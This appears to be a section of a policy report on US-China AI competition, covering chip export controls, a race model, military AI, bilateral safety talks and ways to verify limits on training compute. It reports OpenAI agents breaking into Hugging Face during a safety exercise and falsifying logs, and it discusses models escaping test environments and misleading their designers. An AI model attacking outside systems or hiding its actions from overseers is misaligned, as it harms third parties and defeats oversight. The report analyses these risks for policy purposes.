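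China's chip factories can't yet fill the gap, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The Commission, which advises Congress, cites an estimate that Chinese companies are about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Their factories depend on foreign lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and many of the advanced chips they make with older machines are faulty. Huawei reduced the number of active processing units between two versions of its Ascend chip, probably because too many were defective or it lacked factory capacity.

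The controls have also pushed China to spend more on making its own chips. The Commission cites an estimate of more than $150 billion in state-led investment since 2014, and China was the world's largest importer of chipmaking equipment in 2023. American policymakers face a trade-off, because a rule that slows Chinese developers today also gives Huawei a captive market.

Cloud computing is the easiest way around the export rules, because a chip that stays in Australia or California hasn't been exported to China, even if its user is in Shanghai. The Commission describes how iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on an American blacklist since 2019, rented Nvidia A100s, and how an Australian company used H100s partly for Chinese customers. At the time, the American government had proposed that cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers who train large models, but it had no general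 power to restrict such services.

By late 2026 it was harder to tell how much of China's chip shortage was due to American policy, because Beijing itself was keeping H200 chips out. The evidence suggests that American export controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to do the largest training runs and to run many experiments at once, but have not stopped them from staying within several months of the frontier. Nobody knows how small the gap would have been without the controls.

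### Open-weight models as influence abroad

Luong argues that chip controls affect only one of two loops through which Chinese AI improves. In the digital loop, companies publish models, developers around the world adapt them, and the results help improve the next version. In the physical loop, factories and robots use cheap models and produce data that improves later models. Restricting chips does little to stop the physical loop, because running a small model in a factory needs much less compute than training a frontier model.

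The evidence for the digital loop is stronger. By March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen on the sharing site Hugging Face, more than for any other model family. The physical loop is more speculative, because data from a welding line should improve a model that inspects welds but may not make it better at anything else. Factories also have good reason to keep such data from competitors.

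Price is an important part of the appeal of Chinese models. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both had the same score on a widely used index. A health ministry in a poor country could reasonably choose the Chinese model without any sympathy for the Chinese government.

It is less clear how much influence the Chinese state gains when others build on Chinese models. The number of derivative models is a weak measure, because a student's small experiment counts as much as a product with millions of users. A downloaded model also gives its developer little power over the people who use it, whereas an American cloud company can cut off a customer at once.

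Influence is more likely to come later, through habit. Engineers who have built products around Qwen will tend to choose the next version, and Chinese standards may spread with it. Beijing could then put pressure on foreign users by delaying new versions, and the draft export rules of October 2026 would make such delays easier.

Chinese models may also carry political restrictions abroad. The Commission reports that Chinese regulators require companies to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model will refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. A foreign school that uses such a model may get the same refusals unless someone retrains the model.

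### The proposal for an American Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the Commission's first recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to reaching AGI first, with multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for AI equipment to receive a "DX rating", the highest priority in the Defense Department's system for ordering goods.

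The rating would have mattered more than the money. It would have put the government first in line for chips, electrical transformers and anything else the project needed, although officials could not have seized private property, according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional. General Groves had similar power over scarce materials. Commissioner Michael Kuiken estimated in The Washington Times (2025) that the programme would cost $10–30 billion over several years, less than a tenth of what four American companies invested in 2025 alone.

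The proposal had no milestone that an outsider could check. Lovely points out in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the Commission defined AGI both as AI "as good as or better than" humans and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are very different goals, so Congress could not have known when the programme had succeeded.

One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The Commission's chapter on technology doesn't support this. It describes the 2017 plan's goal of leading the world by 2030, large investments in chips, and military uses of AI. It also cites estimates that Chinese companies were one to two years behind in generative AI, and quotes the head of Baidu complaining that China had too many language models. Lovely and Hyperdimensional both searched the nearly 800-page report for mentions of AGI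 and found them only where the Commission recommended racing to build it.

Helberg may have been right despite the missing evidence, but a proposal to reorganise a large part of the economy should have come with the best evidence available. Evidence that the United States was ahead made the need look less urgent.

A stronger argument for the proposal starts from the Commission's belief that some technologies give a lasting advantage to whoever masters them first. If AGI is one of them, the United States might want to develop it quickly even if China were not trying to. The Commission didn't make this case for AGI in any detail. According to Axios (2025), many in both parties wanted to outcompete China, which may have made a detailed case seem unnecessary.

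The Commission has since published a rather different account. Luong's paper, posted on its website in March 2026, describes Chinese strategy as a bet on wide adoption and constant improvement, not on a single breakthrough model. It also says that the Chinese term for general AI does not imply human-level intelligence. That overstates the case, since many Chinese scientists do use the term for human-level AI, but it is still hard to reconcile with Helberg's claim.

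### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use simple mathematics to work out when competition makes developers careless. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has three relevant features:

- Capability, *c*, is how good the team is at building AI.
- Caution, *s*, is how much it invests in safety, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
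- Enmity, *e*, is how much it minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

Caution slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

Suppose there are two teams and both know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ, and its caution is *s*. The second team can overtake only by being less cautious than the leader by slightly more than Δ. It has two options:

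1. It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the second team values that success at 1 − *e*, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
2. It can cut its caution to just below *s* − Δ and win. It then succeeds with about that probability, so this option is worth *s* − Δ.

The second team stays behind if letting the leader win is worth at least as much:

$$s(1-e) \ge s - \Delta, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

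The leader wants to be as cautious as it can without losing. Caution can't be more than 1, so the leader chooses

$$s_{\text{top}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

The teams are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the level of caution.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's caution | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
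| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

With a lead of 0.2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.4 raises the leader's caution from 0.2 to 0.5. A bigger lead also helps, which is an argument for export controls meant to keep the United States ahead. But controls may also make the two countries more hostile. If they raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance of disaster would still be 50%.

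In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams each get a random capability between 0 and 1, and enmity is 0.4. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete caution and the risk is zero. If both teams know both capabilities, the average risk is about 35%, because they will sometimes find that they are very close in capability.

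By this logic, estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models could make a race worse. But AISI publishes its estimate to warn cyber defenders how long they have before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best, a benefit the race model doesn't include.

### What the model leaves out

The most important assumption is that the first country to build general AI will gain a decisive advantage over the others. If rivals could copy each advance within months, as they have so far, a country that came second would lose little and have less reason to take risks.

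The model also assumes that a team gains speed by being less cautious. This is often true, because testing takes time, but an AI system that attacks outside companies during its tests can also delay its developer. OpenAI lost weeks of training in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Each team in the model makes a single choice, knows how dangerous its AI will be, and can't make an agreement with the others. A country can also contain several competing teams. Alibaba competes with DeepSeek and OpenAI with Anthropic, so companies might cut corners on safety even if the US and Chinese governments got on well.

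Nobody knows how to measure Δ or *e* for real countries, and a four-month lag can't be converted into a lead of 0.2. The model is useful for working out which changes should make a race safer or more dangerous, but not for estimating the actual risk.

### A race that starts with a belief

A team in the model acts on its beliefs about its rival, which may be wrong. If the leader's true lead and the level of enmity are both 0.4, the leader can safely choose complete caution. But if it believes its lead is only 0.2, it will choose a caution of 0.5 and accept an unnecessary 50% chance of disaster.

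Lovely thinks the Commission was encouraging this kind of mistake. He compares its proposal to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy become president and justified a large military build-up. Intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens.

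There are already signs that beliefs about AGI efforts in one country are shaping policy arguments in others. Zhu Song-Chun cited Microsoft's investment in OpenAI when he asked for a Chinese national programme, and US Republican lawmakers then cited Zhu as evidence of China's intentions. South Korean planners later justified their superintelligence institute partly by citing talk of an American "AGI Manhattan Project".

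Acting on a false belief that a rival has a programme can also lead the rival to start one. If Congress had funded the Commission's programme, Chinese leaders would have had much better reason to start their own, and supporters of the American programme could then have said that they had been right. Hyperdimensional adds that the United States might not win such a race, because China can build power stations and data centres quickly and could pool its chips.

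However, waiting for proof is also risky. If China did have a secret AGI programme, the United States might lose its lead before anyone could prove that the programme existed. The sensible response is to look for the traces a large programme would leave, though these would be harder to interpret than the launch sites that satellites counted to settle the missile gap.

### China's armed forces

Chinese policy connects civilian AI to the military. The 2017 AI plan made "military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology between civilian and defence organisations, one of its main tasks. It called for AI to support command decisions, war games and weapons. The plan mentions general AI only once, in a separate part on basic theory.

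Chinese military purchases of AI are fairly well documented. Georgetown's CSET found 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the armed forces awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies were important suppliers, but many contracts went to younger private companies and universities. The notices are good evidence of what the military wants to buy, but they leave out secret contracts and don't show whether the products work.

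Some of these projects use large models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them from the military's main research academy, had adapted Meta's Llama model to answer questions about military matters. They used about 100,000 military dialogues, which is very little data for a language model. In 2025 Reuters found a dozen military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek. The state-owned arms company Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself and support troops.

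A DeepSeek model that plans supply routes is general only in the weak sense that it can do many kinds of task. Drones and target recognition usually need even less generality, and Hyperdimensional doubts that very large models will drive most of the military uses in the Commission's report. The closest official connection to AGI is the major national programme on next-generation AI, whose aims include defence. The programme connects AI research to defence in general, but its public tasks don't include a military AGI.

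The Commission notes that national security probably needs only a fraction of the AI infrastructure that the commercial market does. Export controls strict enough to slow the development of China's largest commercial models could therefore still leave its armed forces with plenty of compute for drones and planning software.

### Russia's wartime use

Russia has used AI in its full-scale war against Ukraine since 2022, but the AI is mostly narrow. In a common drone design, an operator chooses a target on the camera feed, and software then tracks the target and steers the drone towards it. This lets the drone complete its attack if jamming cuts the radio link. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a more autonomous Russian drone, the V2U, which it said could find and choose targets by itself. Ukraine is a party to the war, so its account needs independent confirmation.

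According to the Ukrainians, the V2U carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots that can run image recognition on the drone without a data centre. Russia's shortage of large training clusters therefore hardly affects this kind of weapon, but building it does require a steady supply of small foreign components. The Commission cites an estimate that smugglers had sent Russia about $4 billion worth of restricted chips by June 2024, many of them through Hong Kong. Most Russian weapons use older chips, far from the frontier.

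None of this work depends on strong AI, which the national strategy treats as an aim of basic research.

Russian hackers and propagandists have used foreign general-purpose models. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped two Russian influence campaigns that used its models to write comments and articles. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that used Alibaba's Qwen to write commands, then ran them to collect files from infected computers. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a group that Western governments associate with Russian military intelligence. The hackers reached Qwen through a public online service, so they didn't need a Russian model, their own data centre or the Chinese government's help.

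## Can states with AGI programmes cooperate on safety?

China and the United States have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. Russia has joined statements at the United Nations and in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. But no government is known to have accepted an international limit on how capable its AI may become, or agreed to let foreign inspectors into a laboratory that is trying to build AGI.

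### China's safety framework and institutions

In September 2024 a Chinese national cybersecurity standards committee, guided by the country's internet regulator, published an AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework's list of risks includes a future AI that copies itself, acquires outside resources and tries to take control from people. In version 2.0, a year later, the committee kept this warning and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's general principles. It recommended that people keep the final decision at critical points and be able to stop a system quickly in an emergency.

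There may already be a third version, from 14 September 2026, with more on AI agents and robots. This claim comes from a ChatGPT answer that the translator David Cowhig posted on his blog in *Preventing AI Doomsday? PRC AI Policy* (2026), so it needs checking against the official text.

The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. China's binding rules, from the 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms to the 2023 measures on generative AI, were mainly meant to control information, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025). They still gave the internet regulator a compulsory register of algorithms and experience in questioning AI companies, and officials could use both to enforce a safety agreement.

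In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangerous behaviour. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested recent models and reported that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. The laboratory builds models itself, so it has an interest in this result, but outsiders can repeat its published tests on open-weight models.

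The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025, is China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association gives foreign institutes a point of contact, and several of its leading figures also advise the Chinese government. But it has no known power to make a company hand over a model, and China was not a founding member of the international network of safety institutes in 2024.

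### What China offers other countries

At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in the city. Chinese officials said it would help countries share technology, narrow the gap between rich and poor, and coordinate their rules and standards. The proposal included no limits on frontier models.

At the same conference a year later, on 17 July 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission and other departments released an action plan with similar priorities. According to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026), it covers data, computing power, "ecosystems", industry, talent, standards, governance and ethics. Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) adds details on cross-border data and on training for developing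 countries. Security appears mainly as a promise of closer cooperation, and neither account mentions any duties for developers.

A government that already wants to spread its models abroad gives up nothing by signing up to this agenda, and a country without its own data centres may care far more about cheap computing than about loss of control. Support for China's plan is therefore poor evidence that a government is willing to restrict AGI, though the offer may still be sincere.

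The United States has been forming its own groups. In mid-November 2026 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI declaration that Washington had reportedly signed with nine other countries. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that nobody should divide countries by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. If each power builds its own group, the two countries with the most capable models will have to settle any limit between themselves.

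### Talks between the United States and China

The most specific commitment dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a political statement with no inspections or penalties. It also covers only the final decision, so an AI system could still detect an apparent missile launch and recommend a response, leaving an officer a few minutes to disagree with it.

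A wider understanding from November 2026 has the same weakness. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Xi and Donald Trump had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this did not appear in any written statement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

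Economic officials have handled the talks on AI more generally. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a round in September 2026, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presents as part of consultations on trade. Officials from the two countries had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without producing a joint statement, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls the September round their first AI dialogue. The link to trade gives the talks senior leaders and regular meetings, but it also means a tariff dispute could stop them.

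On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
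| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The White House said he and Xi had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so an "SI incident" could mean a fault in any chatbot or an event involving a system that nobody has built. Neither announcement defines the term, though negotiators could clear up the ambiguity in one sentence.

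#### The November exchange

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and both made statements about AI safety that are compatible with almost any policy. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, whereas in September he had been reluctant to add any.

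The officials' round of talks was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of it, so it is unclear whether it took place. The autumn's known results are the leaders' remarks in Shenzhen and Bessent's account of the military understanding. No shared test or definition of an incident has become public.

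#### What would set off a warning?

The incident channel would be useful if, for example, an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, because Beijing might think it was under attack. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not under attack. Such a break-in is realistic, because OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face and, according to Australia, a government health data portal.

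Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the planned US-China AI incident channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also expects them to need technical staff who can judge a report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan suggests that the threshold should be serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

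That threshold would miss the most useful warnings. A model that escaped from a test environment and did no damage would fall below it, although other developers could learn a lot from the case. A lower threshold would cover more such cases, but companies and governments would have more secrets to protect.

An incident channel is easier to check than most agreements because a country that had, for example, a hospital knocked offline would know whether anyone had called. The channel would still fail if the country receiving the call didn't answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

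### Russia's position

Russia takes part in AI diplomacy mainly where it has a vote or a veto. In August 2025 it joined the consensus when the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI, and the panel publishes assessments but has no power to inspect. In July 2025 Russia also endorsed a BRICS statement that calls for the UN to lead AI governance and stresses national sovereignty and access to technology, but does not bind any member to restrict a model.

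Russia has resisted new rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. Russian diplomats argue that existing law is sufficient and prefer an expert group in Geneva that works by consensus, so any participant can block a result.

Russia, unlike China, did not sign the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI at the British government's 2023 summit. It also does not belong to the network of safety institutes. This is partly because the war in Ukraine has made Western hosts reluctant to invite Russian officials.

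On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, The Korea Times, 2026). They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on nuclear risks but set no date. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply. The declaration was a natural opportunity for Russia to join the American and Chinese position on human control of nuclear weapons, but the three leaders do not appear to have included that position.

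Russia matters more for that promise than for any limit on training. A training run of 10²⁷ calculations would take Russia about 14 years, based on the IT company T1's estimate of the country's chips, so it could accept a ban on runs of that size without changing its plans.

### The scientists' red lines

Scientists have proposed more specific limits than governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China, North America and Europe. They met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. The signatories in Beijing included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, as well as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua and BAAI's founder, Huang Tiejun. They agreed that no AI system should:

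- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

The ban on unapproved self-improvement is the most relevant to AGI. It would cover an AI that created a new system as capable as itself, which is close to what several companies now hope to automate. A company could comply by having a person approve each new model. That approval would be a weak safeguard if the person relied on the AI's own summary of the work, which is why the line against misleading designers matters so much.

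In Venice the scientists asked states to require registration of powerful models, prepare together for emergencies and pay for research on verification. The Shanghai statement called for red lines that other countries could verify and for developers to show that a system was safe before deploying it.

No government appears to have adopted the five red lines, though some policies partly overlap with them. China's framework lists self-copying and power-seeking among its risks, and the European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of losing control. Both ask developers to manage the risks, whereas the scientists wanted a ban on systems that cross the lines.

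The July attack on Hugging Face showed that nobody had the job of deciding whether an incident breached the line on cyberattacks. According to Reuters, nearly 700 agents broke into the platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. The attack appears to have breached the line or come very close, depending on how much damage counts as serious.

The dialogues' more modest success has been to give Chinese and Western scientists a shared list of dangers, which diplomats could use as a first draft. As with scientists' influence on domestic policy, it is hard to show that the dialogues changed any particular official's position.

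### Is a state-run programme easier to restrain?

One argument is that a world with two state AGI programmes would be easier to make safe than one with twenty competing companies. A government that runs its own programme can order it to stop. Its diplomats negotiate on behalf of the people who control the chips, and no private company can sue to overturn the agreement they reach.

The argument is flawed because a state that is able to comply with an agreement may not want to. In the 1930s Germany agreed with Britain to limit its battleships to 35,000 tons. The German state controlled its navy directly and could have kept to the limit, but it built the *Bismarck* at more than 41,000 tons and declared the permitted figure. British observers could see that the ship existed but couldn't weigh it. A data centre poses a similar problem, because outsiders can see the building but not how much training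 happens inside.

Secrecy makes this worse. A state programme would probably have military uses, so its managers would have good reasons to keep inspectors out even if they were obeying the limit. If they refused an inspection, the other side could not tell whether they were hiding a violation.

China's current arrangement is easier to observe because companies publish so much. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. By the formula used earlier for GigaChat, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Anyone can make this estimate, but it depends on the company's figures being accurate. The export rules that China proposed in October 2026 could give Beijing better information about its developers, but outsiders would learn less if companies published fewer models.

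Beijing can bind these companies. Singer and Sheehan describe how it fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and stopped the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group at the last minute. But in 2023 officials softened a draft rule on generative AI after scholars and companies objected. Singer and Sheehan argue that the Party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it fears falling behind.

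If they are right, China would be most willing to restrict its developers when it felt close to the frontier. The United States would probably be least willing to restrict its own developers then, because its lead would be smallest. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, makes a related point about why the September summit achieved little. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

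The American government may be the harder party to bind to an agreement. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and the next president might not keep a predecessor's informal promise.

### A limit on the largest training runs

The two countries could, for example, agree to ban training any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. Compute is a natural thing to limit because inspectors can count chips and lawyers already know the unit. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and China's draft export rules use the same threshold.

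The limit would be about twice the training compute of the largest known American run of 2025 and about 50 times that of the largest released Chinese models. American companies would therefore reach it first, and their Chinese rivals could keep training larger models until they caught up. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would be worse for the United States, since American companies have already passed it. Negotiators would have to offer the United States something in return, perhaps a stronger guarantee that China would stop at the same point.

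Each side would need to make four kinds of declaration.

| Declaration | What the other side could check | Where the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of AI chips | Manufacturers' sales records, counts on site | Smuggled chips and secret domestic production |
| Location of large data centres | Satellite images, power lines, cooling equipment | Many ordinary-looking sites, military bases |
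| Every training run above 10²⁶ calculations | Records of what a sample of chips did | Today's chips don't keep records that a rival could trust |
| Compute rented abroad | Cloud companies' customer records | Front companies, countries outside the agreement |

#### Counting chips

An inspector who counts 100,000 H200s in a building can work out that, at 40% of top speed, they could do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ training calculations in a year, which is over the limit. But the chips could also have spent the whole year answering customers' questions. A count can therefore rule out a violation only if the country has too few chips to exceed the limit.

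The number of AI chips in China is uncertain. American officials can estimate how many Nvidia chips have arrived legally, because an American company sold them, but they know much less about Huawei's output or about smuggled chips. By pushing China to replace Nvidia chips with its own, American export controls may therefore have made a future limit on training harder for Washington to verify.

#### Checking what the chips did

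To tell training from other work, inspectors would have to look at what the chips had been doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a compact record of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a full account of the training run, including the data and settings.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read their records.
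4. They repeat short stretches of the declared run and check that it produces weights that match the records.

Inspectors would not need to look at many chips. A run of 10²⁷ calculations in three months would take about 320,000 H200s, or roughly 15% of China's official AI computing capacity in June 2026. If all the country's chips were alike and a share *p* of them had worked on an illegal run, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *k* chips would be

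$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With *p* = 0.15 and a sample of 20, the chance is 96%. Detecting a run that used only 1% of the chips with similar confidence would require a sample of about 300, which is still manageable.

This is encouraging, but it applies only to declared chips, since a chip in an undeclared building would never be sampled. Both sides would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the records, and no large fleet of chips is known to have such a system today.

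Inspectors would be a security risk because, unlike a missile, a model can be stolen during an inspection by copying its weights. American companies already fear Chinese espionage and would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors. Holding inspections at a neutral site, on computers that both sides had examined, would reduce the risk if the site released only yes-or-no answers. Building such a site would take years of joint technical work, and the American and Chinese governments have not yet agreed on what counts as an incident.

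#### Hiding a run

A state that cheated would probably split the work between, say, ten sites with 32,000 chips each, each of which could pass for an ordinary data centre. Training across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results constantly. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind showed a method in which each group of chips works alone for long periods, which cuts communication about 500-fold. They tested it on small models, so it may work less well for runs near the limit, but inspectors could not safely assume that a large training run needs a single large site.

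Foreign data centres are another gap in verification. The American government recently restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to TechRadar. To obey such rules, cloud companies have to identify their customers, and their records could also help to verify a limit on training, but only in countries that cooperated.

Military sites would be even harder to inspect. If the agreement exempted them, either country could move a forbidden training run to a base. Without an exemption, each country would have to let its main rival examine military computers that are also used to plan operations or analyse intelligence. Governments would probably insist on the exemption, which would make the agreement weakest for the programmes that most resemble the Manhattan Project.

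#### A limit that weakens over time

Even a perfectly enforced limit on training compute would weaken as methods improved. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall to an eighth in two years. A company could then match a model trained with 10²⁷ calculations using 1.25 × 10²⁶, so negotiators would have to cut the limit to an eighth to keep it equally strict. A training run of the new size would need about 40,000 H200s for three months, and would be much easier to hide than the larger run.

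Compute is also a poor measure of some routes to AGI. A company could make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools or by training it on a stronger model's answers. An agent like the one Zhu Song-Chun wants to build, which would learn from little data, might never use close to the compute limit. If AI systems took over much of the research, the halving time could shrink and the limit would become outdated sooner.

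The declarations could also make countries less careful, as two teams may become in Armstrong and colleagues' race model when they learn they are nearly level. But they would have a benefit that the model leaves out, because a country that wrongly believed its rival was far into a secret programme could discover its mistake.

A limit of this kind could give the two countries a few years, mainly by preventing open races to build the largest models. It would have to be lowered regularly and enforced with much more intrusive inspection than either government has discussed. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". More realistically, each government could start by requiring reports of large training runs at home and showing the other a summary. The summaries would be easy to falsify, but officials would at least have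 to agree on how to count the runs.
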